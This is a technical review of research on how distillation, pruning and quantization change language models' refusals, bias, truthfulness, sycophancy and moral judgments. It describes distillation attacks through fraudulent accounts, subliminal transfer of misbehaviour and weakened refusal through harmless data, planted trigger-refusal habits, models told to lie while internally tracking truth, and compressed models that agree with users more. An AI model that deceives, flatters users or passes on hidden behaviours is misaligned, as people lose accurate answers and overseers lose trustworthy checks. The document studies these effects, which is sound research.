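AI companies often warn that models trained on copied outputs lose the original models' safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards." OpenAI told a US House committee that safeguards often "fall to the wayside" in copied models (Taipei Times, 2026). *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asserts that such models learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training but, like the Anthropic and OpenAI statements, gives no measurements to support this.

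The mechanism is plausible because the choice of prompts determines what the student learns. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, makes this point about skills, and it also applies to refusals. Anthropic found that the three campaigns concentrated on reasoning, tool use and coding, which would rarely prompt a refusal. It also reports that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's outputs to teach a restriction that Claude did not have.

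*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment published by OpenAI in which student models trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than students trained on summaries. The experiment measured ability, so it shows that distillation transfers dangerous skills, but not that it removes refusal.

Comparisons of finished models can't settle the question either. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a 2026 comparison in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused less often than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But Moonshot also did its own pretraining and alignment training, so the gap could reflect its safety choices rather than copying. The R1 students are better evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because most of them started with no chat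 training and still refused 59% to 63% of risky questions, about as many as the Instruct models.

Anthropic's later wording fits the evidence better. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the company warns that distillation lets developers copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards." On this view, safeguards are missing because the new developer didn't build them. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on a frontier model's answers to coding and reasoning prompts and the other on comparable answers from people. They could then compare the two models' refusals before and after the same alignment training.

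### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the student learned only what the training text shows. Subliminal learning, as in the panda experiment described earlier, is an exception. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect in *Subliminal Learning* with a similar experiment on GPT-4.1 nano. A copy trained on numbers from a teacher that favored owls named the owl its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Teachers trained to misbehave also passed on some of their misbehavior, even after the researchers filtered the numbers. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

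A short derivation explains why a shared origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's extra training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

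$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's weights never move away from the teacher's overall, whatever the input is about. With a different starting point, the student's outputs respond to its weights in different ways, and the guarantee disappears.

The guarantee covers the total change, not the change in each weight. Suppose the teacher's training raised one weight by 0.4 and lowered another by 0.1, and that for some input, the output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and 2 per unit of the second. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights rise by 0.02 and 0.04, so the second moves away from the teacher's. A trait that depends mostly on the second weight would become weaker in the student, even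 though the student became more like its teacher overall.

Weakened refusal can also pass from teacher to student this way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) weakened teachers' refusals by pushing their activations against the refusal direction, then trained students on harmless data from those teachers. The students inherited part of the weakness. Checking the training text for harmful content would not have caught this.

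How much a student inherits also depends on whether it learns from the teacher's text or from its full probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a planted habit of refusing whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.2% for untrained students. Those that learned from the probabilities refused 20.5%. In one setting, a Gemma student refused 85.5% of triggered prompts after learning from probabilities and 1.5% after learning from text. Knowledge that helps on benchmarks did transfer through text, even when the text was sequences of numbers.

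Training a student on its teacher's full probabilities is not necessarily safe, because it could pass on the teacher's bad behaviors as readily as its good ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which imitating probabilities damaged students' safety more than imitating text did.

Repairing a pruned model comes closer to the conditions of the derivation than other ordinary uses of distillation. The student's weights come from the teacher, and engineers usually have the teacher's full output probabilities. Training the student on ordinary text might therefore restore some refusals as well as fluency. But the derivation assumes that the two models differ only slightly, and deleting half of a model's weights is a large change.

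### Abilities that a fresh student leaves behind

A model can also have abilities it never shows. Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, which is why quantization could bring back unlearned passages from the Harry Potter novels. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether these hidden abilities pass to a student.

To test an idealized form of unlearning, researchers took a model that had an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate another model that had never seen the relevant data. The first model's behavior came to match the second's, but a little further training quickly restored the ability. The researchers then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the same outputs. It behaved the same way but relearned the ability much more slowly. The student's weights had never held the ability, and the outputs it was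 trained on contained no trace of it.

Training from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They suppressed the unwanted ability, mixed random noise into a copy of the weights, and trained the noisy copy to imitate the suppressed model. More noise destroys more of the hidden ability but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

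This result is compatible with subliminal learning because the students start from different weights. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights can pick up traits that never appear in its training data, while one that starts from random weights learns mainly what the teacher's outputs show. A student with random initial weights will therefore probably not learn to refuse if nothing in its training data calls for a refusal, however firmly the teacher would have refused.

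## Social bias in compressed models

In image classifiers, compression can reduce accuracy on rare and under-represented examples while barely changing overall accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that the new errors after pruning fell mostly on a small set of images, many of them atypical or hard to label. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. Few of the photographs showed blond men, and pruning raised error rates most for under-represented groups.

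Compressed language models also change in ways that a stable overall bias score hides, but the changes don't consistently affect the same groups. Much of the increase in bias that researchers have reported comes from models losing the ability to answer "can't be determined".

### Flips behind a stable score

Hua and colleagues ran the largest study of individual answers. They took ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made five quantized versions of each, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits. They compared the 50 quantized versions with the originals on 13 bias datasets, nine with fixed answer options and four with free-text responses.

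Even where the bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of replies flipped between biased and unbiased. The 21% figure comes from a dataset of multi-turn conversations, where another language model, Llama Guard 3, classified the replies. It may be too high, because a human annotator who checked Llama Guard's classifications on the other three free-text datasets confirmed only 64% of the changes. On BBQ and a word-association test, which do not need a judge model, 13% to 14% of answers flipped.

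As with other close decisions, uncertain answers were the most likely to flip. To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to be more or less certain, using about 5,300 BBQ questions, half for training and half for testing. They made the model more certain by training it to prefer "can't be determined" to the stereotyped answer, and less certain by pushing the two answers toward equal probability. After 4-bit rounding, answers flipped more often the less certain the model had become. This is better evidence that uncertainty causes flips than a correlation across questions, although the extra training may have changed more than the model's uncertainty.

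A bias score can change by chance when many answers flip, so Hua and colleagues used a permutation test. If quantization had no systematic effect, it would not matter whether an answer came from the original model or the quantized one. They therefore swapped the two models' answers at random, question by question, and recalculated the change in the score. They repeated this 1,000 times, also resampling the data to allow for variation. The p-value is the share of these simulated changes at least as large as the real one.

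For a simple rate of biased answers, the permutation test works much like McNemar's test, because swapping has no effect on unchanged answers and reverses each flip with a probability of one half. It can also handle scores that combine several kinds of answer.

In the permutation test, 17.8% of the changes were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and 11.4% remained significant after correction for the number of tests. So quantization does sometimes change a bias score, but the significant changes raised and lowered bias about equally often. Significant changes affected about 2% of scores at 8 bits and 9% to 13% at 4 bits, and larger models were not consistently more stable. Quantization also changed how the models ranked. On the multi-turn conversations, Qwen2.5-3B went from fifth least biased to least biased after 4-bit rounding.

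### Do some groups fare worse?

Hua and colleagues report that bias on BBQ worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. These net shifts come from two different models, although the paper describes them as changes within one. The 18.6% worsening is for men in a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the 14.1% improvement is for short people in a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B.

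The improvement could easily be due to chance. BBQ has only 64 of these questions about short people, so 14.1% is a net change of nine answers. About a quarter of the answers to these questions flipped across the model's five builds. If the same share flipped in this build, about 13 answers improved and 4 got worse, and coin tosses produce a split that uneven about 5% of the time. With 50 builds and 20 groups, about 50 of the 1,000 comparisons would be at least this uneven by chance, so singling out the most extreme one overstates the evidence for a real improvement.

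The shift for men is far too large to be explained by random flips. Of the 732 questions about men, 39% flipped, and the net shift is about eight times what random flips would typically produce. But the same build also became 17.0 points more biased on questions about women. The intervals for the two groups overlap (15.4 to 22.1 for men and 14.8 to 19.2 for women), so the build seems to have become more biased on questions about gender generally, not just on those about men.

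Some differences between groups probably exceed chance, but their direction varies between models. On the multi-turn conversations, quantized builds of Ministral 8B became 30 points less biased about pansexual people (interval 25 to 36), while those of Llama-3.2-3B became 22 points more biased about the same group (interval 17 to 27). Errors by the judge could explain part of these changes. On BBQ, the average change across all models was only −1.1 points for short people and +1.6 for men. Other results are too imprecise to compare groups. For one build, the interval for Asian people on a free-text dataset ran from −100 to +100.

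In an earlier study, Xu, Gupta and colleagues also found that bias changed differently across groups while the average stayed stable. They compressed LLaMA-2-13B and measured bias on BBQ. The score for age rose by 9.4 points in an 8-bit build and by 10.6 in a 4-bit AWQ build, while the scores for combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2 and 1.5. It is odd that the two builds agree so closely, because the methods produce different rounding errors and 8-bit rounding usually changes little. Both builds were compared with the same baseline, so an unusually low score for age in the original model would have produced the same pattern.

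The finding from image classifiers therefore applies only partly to language models. Compression mainly changes the hard cases there too, but membership in a particular social group doesn't reliably predict which cases are hard. Language may be a better predictor. Ferrara, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found that quantization damaged fairness most in languages other than English, and they propose protecting the critical weights.

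### Changed preferences or lost abstention

A compressed model can give more stereotyped answers to ambiguous BBQ questions because its preference between the two groups has changed, or because it has stopped answering "can't be determined" and now names a group more often. The common bias scores treat these cases differently. If $n_s$, $n_o$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of stereotyped, other-group and "can't be determined" answers, two scores are

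$$\text{stereotype rate} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_o + n_u}, \qquad \text{net bias} = \frac{n_s - n_o}{n_s + n_o + n_u}.$$

Hua and colleagues use net bias for BBQ, as does *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Xu, Gupta and colleagues use the stereotype rate for ambiguous questions. A model that guesses at random among the three answer options has a stereotype rate of 33% but a net bias of zero.

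Rath and Maliakkal published two studies in May 2026 that also use the stereotype rate, and they conclude in both that compression amplifies bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Each version answered 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times, for 911,100 answers in total. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* used the same questions to test Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini after random, magnitude and Wanda pruning.

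Both papers also give the share of "can't be determined" answers, so the rest can be worked out. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the two before them.

| Model | Build | "Can't be determined" (%) | Stereotyped group (%) | Other group (%) | Net bias (points) | Stereotyped share of answers that name a group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of three | 16 bits | 76.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 74 |
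| Average of three | 3 bits | 63.1 | 24.2 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 92.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Wanda, 70% | 33.7 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 60.5 | 28.2 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | Wanda, 70% | 26.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Original | 79.8 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Wanda, 70% | 27.0 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 3.2 | 52 |

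At 3 bits, the models answered "can't be determined" 13.3 percentage points less often. They chose the stereotyped group 6.7 points more often and the other group 6.6 points more often, so net bias stayed about the same. After heavy pruning, the models chose between the groups almost at random. Gemma gave each of the three answers nearly equally often, so its net bias disappeared even though its stereotype rate had increased fivefold.

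Rath and Maliakkal agree that the models lose the ability to abstain, but they argue that the models then fall back on stereotypes from pretraining. The additional answers split almost evenly, whereas their explanation implies that these answers should lean toward the stereotyped group at least as strongly as the old ones did. A stereotyped answer is no better for the person who receives it if the model was guessing, but the remedy would be to restore abstention rather than to correct a preference.

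The precision study also counts questions that never got a stereotyped answer at 16 bits but got at least one after compression. Their share was 2% to 6% at 4 bits and 6% to 21% at 3 bits. This count leaves out changes in the opposite direction, and questions that had drawn stereotyped answers at 16 bits drew fewer of them at 3 bits.

Perplexity reflects these changes more than the precision study's abstract suggests. The abstract puts the rise in perplexity at less than 3% at 4 bits, but the paper's table gives increases of 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 83% in Phi-3.5-mini, the model with the most newly stereotyped answers.

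In Rath and Maliakkal's pruning study, removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised perplexity by only 3.5% but raised the stereotype rate from 28.2% to 51.9%. They call this a "Smart Pruning Paradox", meaning that the method that best preserves fluency also produces the most bias. But at the same sparsity, the stereotype rate hardly changed in the other two models. Mistral's increase could also come from naming a group more often, without any change in which group it prefers. If the pruned model named a group three times out of four and kept its original 71% preference for the stereotyped one, its stereotype rate would be 53%.

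In the pruning study, 141 of 180 comparisons were statistically significant, whereas about nine would be expected by chance. The tests seem to treat the five answers to each question as independent, although most questions got the same kind of answer every time. Rath and Maliakkal also mention no correction for multiple tests. A third of the comparisons involve random pruning, which destroyed the models' language ability. The overall change is clearly real, but the number of significant results overstates the independent evidence for it.

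#### Direct tests

Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, examined cases in which a compressed model seems less biased. They tested 50 quantized builds of ten small models on BBQ questions with and without enough information to answer. The share of biased answers fell in 26 builds, but 20 of those also answered "can't be determined" more often when the text gave the answer.

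The clearest example was an 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B with both weights and activations quantized. Its biased answers fell by 15.1 points, its unnecessary abstentions rose by 16.0, and its accuracy hardly changed (43.3% to 42.9%). One question describes a Hispanic truck driver who has an exclusive credit card and an African one who pays with food assistance. Asked who has the exclusive card, the original model chose the African driver. The quantized build answered "can't be determined", which is less biased but still wrong.

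Paxton and colleagues then removed the third option from questions that a model had declined to answer, which forced it to choose a group. Quantizing to 4 bits barely changed the choices, and the median difference in rates across models and categories of bias was about one point. This is the most direct evidence that 4-bit quantization mostly preserves preferences, though a few large changes might not show up in a median.

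The measured effect on bias also depends on how the question is worded. Paxton and colleagues used five versions of the prompt, and quantization moved the rate of biased answers in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 builds. If each direction were a coin toss, this would have happened in about three builds. Some shifts are therefore consistent, but for most builds, testing a single prompt could have shown either more bias or less, depending on the prompt.

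Light pruning also affects abstention more than preference for stereotypes. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) used three standard methods to remove a quarter of the weights from each of three models. They measured preference with CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a matching sentence about another group. The score changed by at most 1.3 points in any of the nine pruned models. Abstention, measured as accuracy at choosing the "unknown" answer on BBQ, fell in eight of the nine, by up to 9.3 points.

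The results of Hua and colleagues fit this pattern. Significant changes were most common (41% of comparisons) on a dataset whose score is how often the model fails to choose "cannot answer". They were rare on BBQ, where their scoring method gave "can't be determined" almost no probability even before quantization, so their BBQ results mostly measure the choice between two groups. Individual choices between the groups flipped often, but the overall preference stayed about the same.

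Quantization can make a model's answers less varied without making them more stereotyped. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (Kurtskhalia, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on requests for car recommendations and examples of countries. With 4-bit AWQ, the smallest model was 5.1 points more likely to recommend the same brand in two replies to the same prompt. For one prompt, it went from recommending Tesla in 13 of 20 replies to all 20. Tests specified in advance found no general shift toward stereotypes in any of the models. However, brands and countries are only a rough guide to how a model treats people, and some tests used too few prompts to detect any but large effects.

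### Toxicity, dialect and open-ended text

Multiple-choice tests can't show what a model writes without a list of answers. Toxicity scores measure free text, but heavy pruning can lower them by degrading the output. They can also change differently from stereotyping scores. In the 2024 tests by Xu, Gupta and colleagues, Tülu-2, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA-2, produced almost no toxic text but scored slightly worse than LLaMA-2 on BBQ (8.4 against 7.2, where higher means more bias). Returning Tülu-2 to its pretrained state would therefore have reduced its bias on BBQ.

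The researchers also compared how well the models predicted African American English and "standard" English in tweets and books. The original models were already worse at predicting African American English, and compression made both dialects harder to predict without narrowing the gap. Even with half its weights removed, a model predicted standard English better than the original predicted African American English. The texts also differed in subject and style, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

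Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, studied open-ended text generated by larger and newer models. He tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B at several precisions, along with Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that another developer trained starting from the Qwen model. In the main test, each model continued articles that opened with a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each continuation endorsed the stereotype or rebutted it by challenging, correcting or declining it, and Gemini served as a second judge.

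The original July 2026 abstract of *QuantiBias* described increased bias as the main side effect of quantization and said that standard safety tests miss it. The revised version reports no clear change in bias down to 4.0 bits per weight. At full precision, Qwen's continuations rebutted the stereotype 85.6% of the time and Gemma's 63.4%. In the moderately quantized builds, these rates changed by −1.1 to +4.4 percentage points. Two of those builds were nominally 3-bit but stored more than 4 bits per weight.

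In all four builds at 2.8 bits or below, rebuttals fell sharply.

| Build | Bits per weight | Change in rebuttals (points) | Change in rebuttals, without copied openings (points) | Change in endorsements, Claude / Gemini (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | −3.0 | −0.1 / −0.6 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | −19.7 | +0.3 / −7.5 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | −27.5 | +16.9 / +5.0 |
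| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | −25.0 | +20.4 / +17.4 |

The two Qwen builds just copied the opening of the article in 26% and 53% of their answers. Claude at first counted many of these copies as endorsements, which would have made a failure to write look like prejudice. Gemma and Bonsai continued the article and endorsed the stereotype more often, though the size of Gemma's increase is uncertain because the judges disagree so much. Both judges also found more rebuttals than a human annotator did in a sample of 80 answers, so the changes are more reliable than the absolute rates.

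A multiple-choice test alone would have missed the problem in Gemma, whose accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 98.7% at full precision to 100% at 2.22 bits. But its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 5.7 points, so a refusal test would have given developers some warning. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of harmful requests, but its BBQ accuracy fell by 7.7 points. Neither drop shows how much the models' writing had changed.

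Here too, compression may have removed a restraint rather than created a preference. The article already opens with a stereotype, so a model that no longer rebuts the stereotype and continues the text will tend to endorse it. In a second test, users asked for advice, stories and posts that took a stereotype for granted. Rebuttals fell by 11.6 points in Bonsai and 13.4 in Gemma, but endorsements rose by only 1.8 and 2.4. Bonsai more often did what the user asked without stating the stereotype. More than half of Gemma's answers reached the length limit, so its results are harder to interpret.

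## Truthfulness, moral judgment and self-reports

A compressed model can give a false answer for several reasons, and a single truthfulness score often mixes three abilities. The first is recalling a fact, such as completing "Bhopal is in" with "India". The second is representing whether a statement is true, which can be tested by checking whether the model's activations on false statements like "Bhopal is in China" differ in a consistent way from those on true ones. The third is answering in line with that representation, such as replying "False" when asked about the statement "Bhopal is in China".

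Compression can damage a model's knowledge of facts, its internal distinction between true and false statements, or its use of that distinction when answering. If compression damages the weights that link Bhopal to India, the model loses that fact but can still judge statements about cities it remembers. If the model keeps the fact, its activations for true and false statements may still move closer together, making them harder for later layers to distinguish. Even if those activations stay far apart, the model may answer wrongly because it follows a misleading instruction, agrees with the user, or can't give its answer in the expected form.

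When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, the model's score on questions it had to answer from memory fell from 51.8% to 34.3%, but its score on claims it had to check against evidence barely changed (66.8% to 66.6%). *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that moderate compression preserved well-known and rare facts at similar rates. It also reports that models often stayed fairly confident in answers that had become wrong, so users can't rely on low confidence as a warning.

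### Signals of truth in pruned models

To find out whether a model represents truth, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. A typical probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot a + b)}},$$

where $a$ is the list of activations for a statement, $u$ and $b$ are learned from labeled examples, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. If the probe also works on topics absent from its training, the activations carry a general signal of truth. The model itself may or may not use that signal.

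*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* tested this on short statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, with and without the word "not". The researchers deleted half the weights in each of three chat models, trained new probes on the pruned models, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The table gives the average accuracy of the most stable of four kinds of probe, compared with about 50% for guessing.

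| Model | Original (%) | Wanda (%) | OWL (%) | TPLO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.1 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

Pruning weakened the signal but left most of it in place. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda lowered the probe's accuracy from 93.2% to 85.6%. If the probe's scores for true and false statements follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, the distance between their means fell from 3.0 to 2.1 standard deviations, a drop of almost 30%.

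How much accuracy falls after pruning depends heavily on the probe. Across the four kinds of probe, average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell by between 8 and 27 percentage points. On negated statements about cities, one probe fell from 99.4% to 72.2%, while another, reading activations from the same pruned model, fell only from 99.7% to 95.2%. The pruned model still encoded information that the first probe missed, so a drop in one probe's accuracy is weak evidence that a model has stopped representing truth. The study calls its probes lie detectors, but it tested them on statements supplied by the researchers, not on false answers written by the models.

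The study's remedy, TPLO, combines two ways of deciding how many weights to delete from each layer. OWL, an existing method, deletes fewer from layers with many unusually important weights. The other method deletes fewer from layers where true and false statements are easiest to tell apart. The researchers had first tried this second method alone, but it worked slightly worse than Wanda. TPLO uses OWL's allocation in the early layers and the truth-based one in the rest. Most of its benefit seems to come from OWL. With ordinary web text as calibration data, TPLO scored higher than OWL by half a point or less in two models and lower by more than a point in the third.

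Pruning also lowered TruthfulQA scores. On the multiple-choice version (MC2), Wanda reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 58.7% to 48.8% and Llama-2-13B's from 52.1% to 42.3%. With TPLO, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.6%, or 50.7% when half the calibration data came from TruthfulQA, with correct answers that GPT-4o had expanded. Those data cover the same questions as the test, so the extra 1.1 points may not carry over to other questions.

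Other abilities fell at least as much. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, pruning with Wanda cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 82.5% to 60.5%, not far above guessing. The pruned model still carried a readable signal of whether simple statements were true, even though it could no longer answer many simple questions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions and statements differ in difficulty.

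### Quantized models that are told to lie

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked quantized models directly whether similar statements were true. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, whose two 2-bit versions use AQLM, one with a single large list of stored values and the other with two small lists.

| Build | Plain statements (%) | Negated statements (%) | Two statements joined by "and" (%) | TruthfulQA MC2 (%) |
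| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 58.7 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 56.5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 56.7 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, one list | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 51.7 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, two lists | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 49.5 |

At 4 bits, most models' scores fell only slightly. The main exception was the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 91.8% to 73.7% on statements joined by "and", while the GPTQ build of the same model rose slightly. At 2 bits, the two builds of Llama-3.1-8B differed by more than 40 points on negated statements. According to the paper's text, the version with two lists reduced the damage, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

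Fu and colleagues then put one of 18 instructions before each statement. Six promoted honesty, six were neutral, and six promoted deception, for example "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." The deceptive instructions often produced false answers. But in the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B, probes in the upper layers still separated true from false statements with nearly 100% accuracy, regardless of the instruction. Quantized models can therefore call a statement false while representing it internally as true.

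The full-precision models also answered falsely when told to lie, so the experiment doesn't show that quantization makes models more deceptive, although the abstract describes the false answers as a weakness of quantized models. Lying when told to is also a form of following instructions, so a model might lie less if compression damaged that ability. A better test would apply pressure that a model ought to resist, and count the statements on which the original model stays truthful but the compressed one doesn't.

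### Conflicting results on TruthfulQA

The two studies by Fu's group suggest that pruning harms truthfulness more than 4-bit quantization does. Von Rad and colleagues got different results with the same Llama model. Its TruthfulQA score hardly changed when Wanda removed half the weights (50.9% to 50.6%), and it rose to 58.8% with AWQ. With Wanda's 2:4 pattern, the score fell to 1.7%. Guessing among a few options would score much higher, so this model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read.

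The format of the test probably explains part of the disagreement. MC2 uses prewritten answers, so even a model that can't write a usable reply gets a score. Fu and colleagues also had models write their own answers. The 2-bit build with one list scored 7 points below the original on MC2, but GPT-4o judged its written answers about equally truthful (59.7% against 60.1% for the original) and more often informative (44.2% against 27.5%). The models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, and such replies count as truthful but uninformative. Compression may therefore have changed how often the model answered more than how often it was right.

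DoLa is a decoding method that favors words whose probability rises between a model's earlier and later layers. It raised the MC2 score of the same 2-bit build from 51.7% to 64.4%. When both the build and the original model used DoLa, the gap between them shrank from 7.0 to 2.1 points, so much of what the build needed for the test was evidently still in its weights. DoLa also raised the score of the Wanda-pruned Llama-3.1-8B, but the gap to the original stayed at about 10 points.

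### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measures it by having a user claim to believe an incorrect answer and checking whether the model picks that answer.

Von Rad and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have measured sycophancy before and after compression. At full precision, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.7 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.1, where higher is better. All 17 compressed versions scored lower than their originals, between 1.4 and 3.6, so by this measure they were all more sycophantic. But if the scale runs to 100, like the study's other truthfulness scores, these changes are tiny and even the original models did very badly.

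Reporting the scores as retention makes the changes look large. The AWQ build of Llama scored 2.8, a drop of 0.9 points, so its retention was 76%. Because the study's overall truthfulness score is the average of four retentions, this drop accounts for 6 of the 9 percentage points of truthfulness that the build appears to have lost. The finding needs to be repeated with a clearer measure, such as the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user disagrees.

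Deleting selected weights can reduce sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the effect of deleting weights chosen for their role in yielding to users. In one test with realistic phrasing, the model gave in on 54.2% of questions before the deletion and 35.7% after. Deleting random weights of similar size left the rate at 54.2%. Ordinary pruning doesn't select weights this way, so it could increase or decrease sycophancy, as it can refusal.

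### Moral judgment and answers about the model itself

Von Rad and colleagues also provide the most detailed recent comparison of moral judgment. ETHICS and Social Chemistry test how models judge everyday actions. MoralChoice tests which action they choose in a given situation, and the table includes only the cases with a clearly better option. The last row covers questions about what the model itself can do. All the results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

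| Test | Original (%) | AWQ, 4 bits (%) | GPTQ, 4 bits (%) | Wanda, 50% (%) | Wanda, 2:4 (%) | Minitron-Depth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 69.7 | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| Social Chemistry | 62.8 | 61.1 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 50.4 |
| MoralChoice, clear cases | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 89.4 | 79.6 | 90.4 |
| Own capabilities | 52.5 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 35.7 |

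Four-bit quantization barely changed these scores. The study used 500 questions each from ETHICS and Social Chemistry, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Chance could explain most of the differences between the 4-bit builds and the original. The model with half its weights pruned was slightly better than the original at judging actions, but it chose the clearly worse option, or gave no usable answer, about ten times as often. Qwen2.5-7B was less affected and stayed above 99% on the clear cases in every build.

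The score on questions about the model's own capabilities fell furthest, from 52.5% to 13.2% in one pruned build. Guessing would score higher than 13.2% even with four answer options, so the model was probably repeating one wrong answer or failing to answer in the right form. The score in these builds is therefore weak evidence about how a model represents itself. It fell less in the pruned Qwen models, from 74.2% to between 48.2% and 72.2%.

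Stable averages can hide flips here too, and no study seems to have counted how many moral judgments flip under compression. Such a count would need a baseline, because a model's verdicts can vary between runs even without compression. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four uncompressed models on everyday conflicts from an online forum. Between 4% and 13% of verdicts changed when the same question was repeated, and 24.3% changed when the story was told from another person's point of view. If a quantized model gave a different verdict on 10% of such stories, that could be only the usual variation between runs.

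### Political leaning and stated preferences

The usual test of political leaning is the Political Compass, which asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 propositions and scores them from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social axis. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models at three levels of quantization and in 14 languages. They reconstructed the test's scoring rule and found that only 18 propositions affect the economic axis. Moving one of these answers from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.1 points on average, so a few such changes in the same direction could look like a change of ideology.

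Wording is the other difficulty. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of a model's position $C$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big),$$

where $s$ is one way of presenting the test. The first part is the model's own uncertainty about its answers, and the second is the effect of changing the presentation. If changing the presentation typically moves a model by 2 points, one version of the test locates it only to within about 2 points. An average over 300 versions, the number in this study, locates it to within $2/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.12.

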